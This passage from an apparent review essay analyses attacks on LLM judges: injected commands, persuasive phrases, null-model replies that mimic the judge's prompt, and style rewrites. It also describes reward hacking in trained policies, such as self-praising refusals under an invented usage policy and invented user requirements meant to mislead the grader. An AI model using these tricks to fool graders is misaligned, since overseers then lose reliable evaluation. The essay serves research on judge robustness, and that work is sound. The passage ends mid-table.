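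Special training and reasoning ability did not clearly protect judges from attack either. In a wider comparison, attacks on pointwise scoring succeeded 69% of the time against JudgeLM-13B, a model trained specifically for judging, 71% against OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 75% against DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Although these rates are close, the average iSDR, which corrects for quality, was 0.56 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.12 for GPT-4o, or nearly six marks out of ten compared with about one.

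The attacks were much less effective against PAI-Judge, a commercial judging service from Alibaba. An irrelevant text scored 2 out of 10, and none of Li and colleagues' hand-written manipulations changed that score. But adding text from an automated search, padded with a long meaningless ending, raised it to 8.

### Preference questions and code reviews

The second comparison measures attacks against each judge's original verdict, which avoids the main fault of P-ASR. In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and three smaller open models from Google and Meta as judges. They recorded each judge's verdict without an attack, then counted an attack as successful if it moved a score by at least two points or changed the winner of a comparison.

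Maloyan and Namiot used 50 items from each of four sources. Two contain questions and answers for which the judge predicts human preferences, one from general conversation and one from AI-assisted search. The third is MT-Bench, a set of chat questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote, and the fourth is a collection of programming problems and solutions that Maloyan and Namiot assembled.

Basic injection is a plain command to give a high score. The second attack puts a string of rare words before the command, and the third surrounds it with text that looks relevant to the task. The fourth uses a search that repeatedly alters the manipulation and keeps the versions that work best. The table gives success rates averaged over the five judges:

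| Task | Basic injection | Rare words | Relevant framing | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference | 63.4% | 50.3% | 61.3% | 68.7% |
| Search answers | 61.0% | 50.8% | 60.6% | 67.2% |
| MT-Bench | 42.5% | 36.2% | 48.7% | 54.3% |
| Code review | 38.9% | 32.7% | 45.2% | 51.8% |

The ranking of tasks by attack success hardly changes from one attack to another. Code review was the most resistant task every time, although the automated search still succeeded there in about half of attempts. The gap in success rates between human preference and code review was 24.5 points for basic injection and 16.9 for the automated search, so better attacks seem to reduce code review's advantage.

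Maloyan and Namiot suggest that preference judgements are more subjective and depend less on specialist knowledge. In arguing this, they group MT-Bench with code review as a "technical" task. But MT-Bench has eight kinds of question, including creative writing, role-play and the humanities as well as mathematics and coding. Much of it is open-ended material that, by their reasoning, should be easy to manipulate.

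If MT-Bench is mostly subjective, the results count against their explanation, because its attack success rates are close to those for code and far from those for human preference. Search answers are also hard to classify as subjective or objective, since people may prefer one for its style, but many search questions have factual answers.

The two-point threshold could also favour some tasks, because a solution that already scores 9 out of 10 can't gain two points. If the programs started with higher scores than the chat answers, code review would look more robust for this reason alone.

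### How certain the gap is

Maloyan and Namiot give margins of error that are too small. For 63.4% on human preference they report plus or minus 4.4 points, and for 38.9% on code review plus or minus 3.5, each from 250 trials. The usual formula for a proportion gives about 6 points in both cases:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = 1.96 × √(0.634 × 0.366 ÷ 250) ≈ 0.060

Their margins also grow with the success rate. In the results for individual judges, a success rate of 25.3% has a margin of 2.9 points and a rate of 73.8% has a margin of 4.9, with the same number of trials. The two margins should be almost equal, because with equal trials the margin depends on p(1 − p), which is nearly the same at both rates.

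The 250 trials for each task come from five models judging the same 50 items, so they aren't fully independent. If all five judges react to the same peculiarities of an item, the effective sample size is closer to 50. The 24.5-point gap for basic injection would then have a margin of error of about 19 points and still exceed it, but the 16.9-point gap for the automated search would fall within its margin. The 3.6-point difference between MT-Bench and code review under basic injection is well within the margin of error whether the sample size is taken as 50 or 250.

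Maloyan (2026) reuses these experiments in a doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, and gives a more realistic margin of error of 12 to 14 points for a single judge on a single task when the success rate is near 50%. According to the thesis, an analysis of one task with 50 items per condition can reliably detect only differences of about 28 points or more.

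It is also not entirely clear what the task averages contain. If every judge faced every task and attack equally often, averaging over judges and averaging over tasks should give the same overall rate. In the published tables, the success rate for basic injection is 49.3% averaged over judges and 51.5% averaged over tasks, and the task average is also higher for the other three attacks. These differences are small, but too large to be explained by rounding.

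A more important problem is that Maloyan and Namiot's comparison between tasks probably pools attacks written into the submitted work with attacks on the judge's own instructions. Basic injection succeeded 42.3% of the time in the submitted work and 58.7% of the time in the judge's instructions, and the average over tasks is close to the midpoint of these two numbers. The writer of a summary or a program wouldn't normally be able to change the judge's instructions. For attacks in the submitted work alone, the gap between preference and code tasks could be larger or smaller than the published one.

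Basic injection succeeded 66.7% of the time on Gemma-3-4B and 29.8% on Claude 3 Opus, a wider gap than any between tasks. Committees resisted attacks better than single judges. With seven models of mixed design, the success rate fell to between 10% and 19%, depending on the attack.

A command has to work on each model in a committee separately, and these attacks often failed when Maloyan and Namiot moved them from open models to GPT-4 and Claude. But Mukherjee and colleagues found that LLM judges share a standard of quality which averaging doesn't remove, so a manipulation that exploits this standard might get past a committee more easily.

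### Changed verdicts and close calls

A judge might change its verdict after any interruption, whatever the interruption says, and comparing verdicts before and after an attack doesn't rule this out. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) included controls for this. GPT-4o and a smaller version of it chose the better response in each of 100 pairs from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, another set of general instructions. The judges then received follow-up messages while the responses stayed the same. The study didn't test manipulated responses, but the cross-task experiments lack controls like these.

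The judges changed 2 of 200 decisions when they repeated the comparison, and none after a neutral request to reconsider. They changed 49% when given an argument for the response they had rejected. The most effective messages said that outside experts disagreed with the verdict, and judges reversed 74% of their decisions after reading them.

Dutta and Moharir then chose which response to argue for without regard to the judge's first decision, and the share of changed verdicts fell to 19.4%. The judges chose the recommended response no more often than they had after the neutral request, so roughly as many verdicts must have moved away from the recommendation as towards it.

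A study that counts any changed winner as a success would record all of those reversals as successful attacks. Maloyan and Namiot define success this way, so some of their successes may be instability that an attacker couldn't exploit. If judges are less stable on preference questions than on code, instability could account for part of the gap between the tasks. Researchers could measure how much by adding irrelevant text of the same length as the attack to the same items.

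The experiment also offers some evidence on why attack success differs across tasks. When the messages opposed the first decision, verdicts changed 43% of the time on the 83 pairs where the two judges had initially agreed, and 75% of the time on the 17 pairs where they had disagreed. The second group is small, but the difference supports the idea that manipulation works better when the original decision was uncertain.

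However, a subjective task doesn't always leave judges uncertain. Every judge may agree on which of two summaries is better if they differ enough in quality, while judges may disagree about which of two proofs is valid if both are hard to follow. Neither Li and colleagues nor Maloyan and Namiot matched their tasks for how close the judges' decisions were before the attack, so their results can't separate the effect of a verifiable criterion from the effect of comparing an obviously wrong answer with a right one.

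### Judges of 2026

Many of the judges in these comparisons are small or old, and newer ones resist the simplest attacks much better. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) tested eight systems on input moderation, the task of deciding whether a user's request is safe to answer. The systems included GPT-6 Astra and other LLM judges, classifiers built for safety work, and a system called Jev. Commands to ignore the judge's instructions and claims that excused the request succeeded at most 6% of the time. The 6% rate came from a user claiming to be a researcher, and GPT-6 Astra was one of the judges affected. A command to ignore the question the judge had been asked never worked on any of the eight.

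This result makes Maloyan and Namiot's rates of 39% to 63% a poor guide to current models. It doesn't prove that basic injection would now fail on the tasks they used, because moderation is different from grading summaries. The moderation systems were also more vulnerable to attacks aimed at the severity score, a rating of how harmful a request is, than to plain commands.

The study also compared the systems on detecting phishing, where someone poses as a trusted party to obtain information or money. Jev was the hardest system to fool on moderation but not on phishing. A judge's resistance on one task is therefore weak evidence about its resistance on another, even when both tasks involve judging safety.

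## Summaries, dialogue and other open-ended text

A judge can check a summary's facts against the article, but it usually has even less to check in dialogue and creative writing. Early experiments on such text added a phrase to finished work and measured how much the grade rose. More recent ones train a model to score well with a judge and examine what the model learns to write.

### A phrase that raises any grade

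Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, searched for a short phrase that would raise the grade of whatever text it followed. They used two datasets that people had already rated. SummEval has 100 passages with 16 machine-written summaries each, rated for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. TopicalChat has 60 conversations with six possible replies each, rated for coherence, continuity, engagingness and naturalness. In both, the overall score is the average of the four ratings.

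Raina and colleagues searched for phrases using FlanT5-XL, an open model with 3 billion parameters, as the judge, and needed only 40 summaries and 24 replies. They ran a separate search for each attribute and each form of judging, then tested the phrases on passages not used in the search. Most words in the pointwise phrases were obscure terms of praise and added nothing to the text.

The table shows how four words changed FlanT5's verdicts. Ranks compare the altered text with unaltered ones, so a text with no advantage would rank 8.5 on average among the 16 summaries and 3.5 among the six replies.

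| Attribute | Pointwise score out of 5 | Pointwise rank after | Chance of winning a comparison | Comparison rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall | 3.73 → 4.74 | 1.03 | 50% → 51.3% | 7.96 |
| Summaries, factual consistency | 3.88 → 4.35 | 1.71 | 50% → 57.1% | 6.32 |
| Dialogue, overall | 2.93 → 4.63 | 1.07 | 50% → 53.9% | 3.16 |
| Dialogue, continuity | 3.02 → 4.32 | 1.86 | 50% → 54.1% | 3.12 |

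With pointwise scoring, a search could move nearly any summary, however bad, to first place on overall quality, but the same kind of search gained about half a place with comparison.

The pointwise continuity figures given for FlanT5 probably belong to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The detailed results for the two judges are identical, and every average in them is a multiple of 1/48. Whole-number scores on the 48 test conversations would produce this pattern, and GPT-3.5 was the only judge that gave whole-number scores.

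### Factual consistency against overall quality

Factual consistency is the easiest of these attributes to check, because a consistent summary contains only statements that the article supports. In pointwise scoring, the phrase closed 42% of the gap between the average consistency score and the maximum of 5, compared with 80% for the overall score. But a summary with the phrase still ranked near the top for consistency, so the difference offered little protection in practice.

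In comparisons the order was reversed, and consistency was easier to manipulate than overall quality. One possible reason is that the attribute FlanT5 judged better also changed. Its pointwise scores correlated better with human ratings on consistency (0.38) than on overall quality (0.25), while its comparisons correlated better on overall quality (0.55) than on consistency (0.47). In both cases, the attribute that FlanT5 judged better was harder to manipulate. This fits the argument that a judge's ability to check a criterion matters more than whether the criterion is checkable. However, these are only two cases, and each attribute had its own phrase, so the search may have found a better phrase for one attribute than for the other.

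Raina and colleagues then gave the pointwise phrases to three other judges. The table shows the average rank of the altered text, again with 8.5 or 3.5 meaning no effect:

| Judge | Summaries, overall | Summaries, consistency | Dialogue, overall | Dialogue, continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.48 | 7.63 | 3.79 | 1.86 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.46 | 10.07 | 2.98 | 1.22 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.30 | 7.82 | 1.09 | 1.17 |

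All the phrases have four words except the one for GPT-3.5 on consistency, which has one. On summaries, the phrases mostly failed to carry over to other models, and some lowered the grade. The exception was Llama-2, on which the phrase for overall quality worked but the one for consistency hardly did. This difference is weak evidence for checkable criteria, because Llama-2 barely distinguished between summaries on consistency even before the attack, when the average scores of the 16 systems all lay between 2.27 and 2.39.

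The continuity phrase worked on every judge, although it should be fairly easy to tell whether a reply follows from the conversation. Raina and colleagues write that their phrases made these judges return the maximum score regardless of the text. This is nearly true for GPT-3.5 on continuity, where a single word raised its average score from 3.02 to 4.85 out of 5. Mistral and Llama-2 reached only about 3.3, but the altered replies still came first because these judges scored the other replies even lower.

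UniEval, a model trained specifically to evaluate summaries, was harder to manipulate. It scores each attribute from 0 to 1. When Raina and colleagues ran their search directly against it, the resulting four-word phrases left the consistency score at 0.89, lowered the overall score from 0.80 to 0.73, and raised fluency only from 0.74 to 0.77.

### Why comparison helped

In pointwise scoring, an attacker needs a phrase that the judge associates with a high score. In a comparison, the phrase has to beat a rival text that differs for each item, and Raina and colleagues suggest that this makes it harder to find a single phrase that works across items.

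They also suggested that the phrase struggled because the judge saw each pair in both orders, but their results imply that most of the protection must come from something else. The judge answered "A" or "B", so to win both times the phrase had to push it towards "A" when the altered text came first and towards "B" when it came second. They repeated the search with the altered text kept in one position. When it always came first, the best published phrase raised its chance of winning from 41.5% to 50.0%. When it always came second, the best published phrase raised the chance from 58.5% to 62.6%. The best phrase for both orders had gained 4.5 points, so fixing the position helped the attacker a little at most.

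*UniCreative* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for creative writing, also favors comparing texts during training, because a score such as 8 out of 10 has no fixed meaning without another text to compare against. It argues that comparison reduces reward hacking too, including padding answers to get a better rating from the judge.

### When style is the main difference

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found the opposite. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, recorded which answer each of four open judges preferred, and told a model to rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style without changing the facts or correcting any errors. The new style reversed about 35% of the preferences in pairwise comparison but only 9% when the judges scored each answer separately. Size did not help, since a Llama model with 3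 billion parameters changed 33% of its pairwise verdicts and one with 70 billion changed 38%.

Some of these reversals may have been reasonable, since a more confident or fuller answer can be better. The count also includes verdicts that any rewrite would have changed, because the baseline was the original wording.

A second experiment avoids the first problem by using a criterion that a program can check. Tripathi and colleagues wrote 400 tasks with formatting rules, such as a set number of paragraphs or certain keywords, and told the judges to consider only whether a response followed the rules. When two responses both followed every rule, the judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons, and often chose the response with the irrelevant style. When the judges scored each response separately, they gave equal scores to 85% to 93% of the pairs.

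Tripathi and colleagues then made some of the rule-breaking responses more assertive. Pairwise judges became much worse at picking the response that had followed the rules, especially when the other broke only one or two of them, for example by leaving out a keyword or adding an extra paragraph. Pointwise accuracy hardly changed.

These results may slightly overstate how well pointwise scoring resists manipulation. On a seven-point scale, a small change in the judge's opinion can still leave two answers tied, while a comparison turns the same change into a win. A developer who ranks models by wins would still see the effect. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons and moved less in one based on scores.

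These results are compatible with those of Raina and colleagues. A rival text helps when it makes clear that the manipulated one is worse, but not when the two are about equally good, because style is then the clearest difference between them. Comparison had an advantage in RobustJudge, but the rival there was always a reference answer, so the same advantage shouldn't be expected when the judge compares answers from two similar models.

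Comparing two texts also can't correct a judge's preferences. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), LLM judges compared sections of published research papers with sections that models had written for the same papers. They preferred the models' versions in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writing model and the judge. Adjusting the grading criteria to favour a training set of human-written sections reversed this preference on new papers. Treating the judges' original preference as a mistake assumes that the published section is better, which won't always be true, and the adjusted criteria might reward signs of human authorship as well as quality.

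*The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compares a pairwise judge with a human reviewer on 30 pairs of stories and other creative pieces. The two agreed 63.3% of the time about which piece followed the instructions better, but only 40.0% of the time about which was better written. Yet when the order of the pieces was reversed, the judge's verdicts on writing quality were more stable (83.3%) than those on instruction following (76.7%). With only 30 pairs, both differences could be due to chance.

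### An irrelevant reply that won comparisons

Comparing responses should at least expose one that makes no attempt at the task. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested this with "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the question. (This is not the Zheng behind MT-Bench.) They submitted null models to three benchmarks that used a 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge.

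Praise and pleas did not work. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares each response with one from GPT-4, constant replies that merely argued for their own merit won less than 1% of the time. A reply that imitated the layout of the judge's prompt did far better. It presented the judge with a false comparison, and the judge seems to have evaluated that instead of the real one. Zheng, Pang and colleagues then improved the reply with an automated search:

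| Benchmark | Form of judging | Imitated layout | With automated search | Best genuine model listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Comparison | 76.8% | 86.5% | 78.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | Comparison | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | Pointwise, out of 10 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The search used a public set of questions and none of the benchmarks' own, so keeping the test questions secret would not have prevented this.

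Comparison offered little protection here because the attack changed what the judge compared. The other answer was still in the prompt and was plainly better, but the judge no longer treated it as a candidate. Showing the answers in both orders didn't help either, since Zheng, Pang and colleagues designed the reply to win from either position.

AlpacaEval adjusts its win rates for length so that models can't gain by padding their answers. The null model's reply was short and had no content, and this adjustment raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

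How well the imitated layout worked depended on the judge. With two Llama-3 models judging AlpacaEval, it won less than 3% of the time, possibly because these models were worse at following instructions and so less easily misled by false ones. After a longer search against each of them, the null model won about 95% of the time. A judge that resists a hand-written attack may therefore be vulnerable to an attack tuned to that judge.

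Zheng, Pang and colleagues also tried two defences. The first kept the judge's exact prompt private and published only reworded versions. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, a reply tuned on four reworded prompts still won 92.1% of the time on the original. The second defence rejected text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. They set the limit just high enough to accept all of GPT-4's normal answers, and the reply with the imitated layout passed.

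Raina and colleagues had been more hopeful about perplexity. On a test set in which half the texts carried one of their phrases, their best filters had F1 scores of about 0.70 to 0.82. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are altered with the share of altered texts that the filter catches. Flagging every text would give an F1 of 0.67, so the weakest of these filters were hardly useful.

These judges are now old, but more recent ones can still be misled about what they are comparing, as training experiments from 2026 show.

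### Training a model against a judge

Liu and colleagues studied reward hacking on general user requests, where no program can check the answer. They asked whether a reasoning judge, which writes out its thinking before grading, is safer to train against than one that grades immediately.

Liu and colleagues needed an independent measure of quality, so they chose a stronger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge. It scored about 164,000 responses on a scale from 0 to 9. They used these scores to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the non-reasoning judges only to predict the scores. They first trained the reasoning judges to reproduce both gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and its scores, and then trained them further with reinforcement learning.

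Next, Liu and colleagues trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to earn high scores from these small judges. They tested each trained model, called a policy, on 1,000 new requests, scoring its responses with both the judge used in its training and the gold-standard judge.

All the non-reasoning judges led to reward hacking. Most policies earned nearly the maximum of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. A larger judge only delayed the fall, and penalising the policy for moving too far from its original behaviour did not prevent it.

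Policies trained against the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also earned nearly 9 from their own judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster.

How closely a judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b beforehand did not predict this difference. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance:

| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' final scores from gpt-oss-120b |
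|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Low |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with grading criteria from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Low |
| Reasoning, 4B, without copying gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.1 | Low |
| Reasoning, 4B, after copying it | 85.9 | High |
| Reasoning, 8B, after copying it | 89.3 | High |

Agreement was measured on ordinary responses, which a policy soon stops producing during training, so it can be a poor guide to whether a judge will lead to reward hacking. In the second and fourth rows, the judge that agreed more with gpt-oss-120b led to reward hacking and the one that agreed less did not, at least by gpt-oss-120b's own scores.

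### What the policies wrote

Liu and colleagues then read 100 responses from a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B and trained against the 4B reasoning judge. All were self-praising refusals based on an invented usage policy. In one case, the Llama policy refused to write an essay on which habits to change to become successful. In its reasoning, gpt-oss-120b accepted the invented rule, and it gave the refusal a 9. These responses were long and tailored to each request, unlike the stock openings in the mathematics run that collapsed.

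The instructions to gpt-oss-120b already included a warning about responses designed to get high scores. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions to target this trick, but the trick still worked.

It also worked on a different judge. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's response with one from a baseline model. Liu and colleagues submitted this policy and another based on the same 8B model, which they had trained with a judge that made comparisons. The table gives the win rates after the benchmark's correction for style:

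| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| 8B policy, trained with comparisons | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| 8B policy, trained with scores | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

On creative writing, GPT-4.1 ranked both policies' responses above its own. The first policy did much worse on the hard prompts, which include software and mathematics questions. This may be because such tasks are easier to check, especially as the judge had to write its own answer to the hard prompts before comparing the two responses, but the baseline there was also a stronger model. The second policy did almost as well on the hard prompts as on creative writing, so any protection they gave did not hold against a better manipulation.

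Training with comparisons did not prevent reward hacking either. For each request, the second policy wrote several responses, and each response's reward was the share of the others it beat. This took roughly six times as long as training with scores because of the number of comparisons.

The resulting policy wrote false signals that the text had ended, praised its own answer repeatedly, and invented user requirements that its own answer met but the rival answer didn't. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real and mark the rival down. This last tactic requires a rival answer, so comparing answers gave the policy another way to manipulate the judge.

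The policies based on the two Qwen models transferred less well to Arena-Hard, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the starting model made the difference. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b also come from the same company, so they may share weaknesses. A test with Gemini 2.5, the benchmark's other standard judge, would have shown more about how widely the trick works.

### What a high score from the gold-standard judge means

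Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning judges are more effective than non-reasoning ones, because policies trained with reasoning judges receive high scores from gpt-oss-120b. This is true if gpt-oss-120b's scores define quality, since the reasoning judges trained policies to meet its standard more faithfully. That could be valuable if the standard came from a source that was harder to fool.

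A judge that closely imitates another judge also inherits its weaknesses. The policies trained on non-reasoning judges probably exploited errors that only their own judge made, so their scores from gpt-oss-120b, the gold-standard judge, fell. The reasoning judges had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, so a response that fooled one of them was more likely to fool gpt-oss-120b too. In that case the gold-standard score rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting a shared error, and the policy with the higher score was useless to someone who wanted an essay.

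The slow gains before the sudden rise may have been real improvements, but we can't tell from gpt-oss-120b's scores. Reading only 100 of the responses was enough to reveal the trick. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants a known bias in the training judge and looks for its effects, which also avoids depending on a gold-standard judge.

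### Splitting quality into smaller questions

A developer can also try to make a subjective criterion easier to check by dividing it into a rubric, a list of specific requirements for each question. The judge decides whether a response meets each requirement, and the reward is the weighted share of requirements met. If three requirements have weights of 5, 3 and 2, a response that meets the first two earns 0.8.

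In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model in this way on open-ended medical and scientific questions. They checked the results with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Using judges from three different companies makes a shared weakness less likely than using a single gold-standard judge, though Mahmoud and colleagues don't rule it out.

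They measured how often all three panel members rejected a requirement that the training judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this rate grew from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. So gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues had used as their gold standard, was much harder to exploit on narrow questions, but the panel still unanimously rejected a sizeable share of the new credit it gave.

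Both training judges made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many as the other judge. The judges accepted responses that met only part of a requirement, credited claims that the responses only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point.

A more accurate judge did not solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical model trained with gpt-oss-120b to the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

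The panel could also be wrong without the rubric, but the usual bias towards long answers can't explain its preference, since training had made the responses much longer. The rubrics are a better explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and under 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. A model can therefore raise its score by adding material that meets the requirements, even if the answer as a whole gets worse.

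## Mathematics, with and without a reference answer

A mathematics problem usually has one correct answer, regardless of how well a solution is written. LLM judges have still given wrong solutions higher marks for including a persuasive sentence, and have accepted replies that contain no mathematics. Programs that compare final answers mostly avoid both failures, but they reject many correct answers.

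### Persuasion without a reference answer

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues had 14 judges mark solutions to mathematics problems from 0 to 5 without a reference answer. The problems came from six collections, up to 100 from each, and ranged from elementary arithmetic to college-level statistics. For each problem, GPT-4o wrote a solution with a deliberate mistake, and people checked that the solutions were coherent. Hwang and colleagues then added one of the seven kinds of persuasive claim described earlier, without changing the mathematics.

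The table covers the four judges with the most detailed results. The middle column gives each judge's lowest and highest averages on the six collections.

| Judge | Average score before persuasion | Largest rise from one kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 3.88 to 4.40 | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.62 to 3.64 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 2.58 to 3.29 | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.02 to 3.70 | 3.4% |

The 8.0% rise took GPT-3.5's average on one collection from 3.88 to 4.19, or about a third of a mark.

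The high scores before persuasion are a bigger problem than the small increase persuasion caused. On five of the six collections, both Qwen models scored the wrong solutions at about 3.5 out of 5 before any persuasion. Some of this may be fair partial credit, since a solution with one mistake can be mostly sound. But a judge that found the mistakes and marked strictly for correctness would have given much lower scores. These judges seem to have checked the solutions weakly or not at all.

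The harm from the extra fraction of a mark depends on how the developer uses the scores. If correct solutions average 4.8, for example, a wrong one whose score rises from 3.5 to 3.6 is still easy to distinguish from them. The same increase could matter more in reinforcement learning.

GPT-4o gave the lowest marks of the four judges. Persuasive claims lowered the average score it gave in 28 of the 42 combinations of claim and collection, and raised it in the other 14. A claim that most people agreed with the solution lowered the average on all six collections, by up to 6.5%.

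Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge they tested is vulnerable, but they average the effect of each kind of claim only over cases where the score rose. This makes weak claims look effective. Pleas for pity reportedly raised scores by 0.89% on average, but that figure covers only 7 of 24 cases. Over all 24, they lowered scores by about 1%. Leaving out the other cases makes little difference for the strongest kind of claim, reminders that the judge had approved similar reasoning before, which raised scores by 3.55% in the successful cases and by about 3.2% overall.

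Combining claims also increased their effect. When Hwang and colleagues paired such a reminder with an appeal to Qwen2.5-14B's identity as a logical model, the scores it gave rose by 5.8% to 10.6%, depending on the collection. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion helped against some claims but not others. Asking it to explain its reasoning before scoring tended to make the manipulation more effective, because the persuasive claims often appeared in the explanation.

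They also had this judge compare two solutions to each of 100 problems. Before persuasion, it preferred the first set 36% of the time and the second 41%, and called the rest ties. Adding a reminder of past approval to the first set raised its share to 42%, while the second set's barely changed, at 40.5%. On balance, the gain came from ties, much as style decided comparisons between equally good chat answers.

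### What judges rely on when they don't check

In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed judges two solutions to the same problem, without a reference answer, and asked whether both, only one or neither was right. The best judge overall, Llama 3.1 70B, was correct 90% of the time on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, but only 61% of the time on the harder competition problems in MATH.

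The larger judges recognised more than 95% of the pairs in which both solutions were right. They did worst when both were wrong, so they tended to err by accepting wrong solutions.

When exactly one solution was right, the judges usually chose it if the stronger model had written it, but often chose it less than 20% of the time if the weaker model had. Stephan and colleagues suggest that stronger models write in a more convincing style, which misleads the judges when those models are wrong.

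To test this, Stephan and colleagues trained simple statistical classifiers to predict the judges' verdicts from the words in the solutions, or from the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. The classifiers were right about 70% to 75% of the time. This result is not enough to support their interpretation that the judges largely ignore the reasoning. Stronger models have a recognisable style and are also right more often, so style would partly predict the verdicts of even a judge that checked every line. The low scores on right answers from weaker models are better evidence, because those answers are correct but written in a style associated with wrong ones.

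A judge that can't check a solution can reasonably guess that an answer written in the style of a strong model is correct. When Stephan and colleagues counted which of two models' answers each judge preferred overall, this guess helped the large judges identify the better model every time. Relying on style becomes a weakness once someone can copy the style without the accuracy. Stephan and colleagues also found that a judge model was often more useful as a third solver. On average, a majority vote among the two original answers and the judge's own was at least as accurate as letting the judge choose.

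### Replies with no answer in them

A reference answer should make persuasion and style matter less. Zhao and colleagues gave judges both the question and a reference answer, but the judges still accepted some replies that contained no answer. The ten replies tested were a blank, three single punctuation marks, and six stock openings for a solution, in four languages. The table gives false positive rates averaged over these ten replies. The multi-subject questions cover factual and common-sense topics, and AIME is an advanced competition for school students.

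| Judge | Multi-subject | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% |

Every judge in the table accepted more of these replies on GSM8K and MATH than on the multi-subject questions. The exactness of mathematics therefore did not make the judges harder to fool, even when they were given the correct answer. The multi-subject questions also have reference answers, so this result does not compare verifiable criteria with subjective ones.

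Harder problems had no consistent effect either. GPT-4o was at its best on AIME, where Claude 4 Sonnet was at its worst. A developer choosing between them would have picked Claude after testing only on GSM8K, but GPT-4o after testing only on AIME. The judges also had different weaknesses. On MATH, Claude accepted a blank reply 57.7% of the time, more often than any stock opening, while GPT-4o's highest acceptance rate was 42.6%, for one of the stock openings.

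In the collapsed training run described earlier, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. On 5,000 other test questions, 94% of the trained model's responses consisted of the same two-word opening, and almost all the rest were similar phrases. The judge accepted about 90% of the responses.

### Solving the problem and ignoring the reply

Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that large judges fail because they solve the problem themselves. Such a judge compares its own answer with the reference answer, finds that they match and outputs "yes" without considering the reply. Zhao and colleagues saw Claude 4 do this sometimes and other models only rarely. Al Masoud and colleagues repeat the hypothesis in their survey but present it as the root cause.

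The main evidence comes from prompts that omit the question, which leaves the judge nothing to solve. Without the question, the false positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a collection of open-ended questions from many fields. Removing the question also lowered the rate of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, from 22.1% to 6.1%, although Zhao and colleagues think models of that size do compare the answers. The comparison may be easier without the question, since the judge sees little besides a reference such as 408 and a reply that clearly doesn't match it.

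Some of their other results provide a better test. If a judge solves the problem and ignores the reply, it should accept empty replies most often on easy problems and least often on problems it can't solve. Zhao and colleagues gave four judges the chance to reason in writing before each verdict, and took the majority of five verdicts:

| Judge | Reasons first? | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
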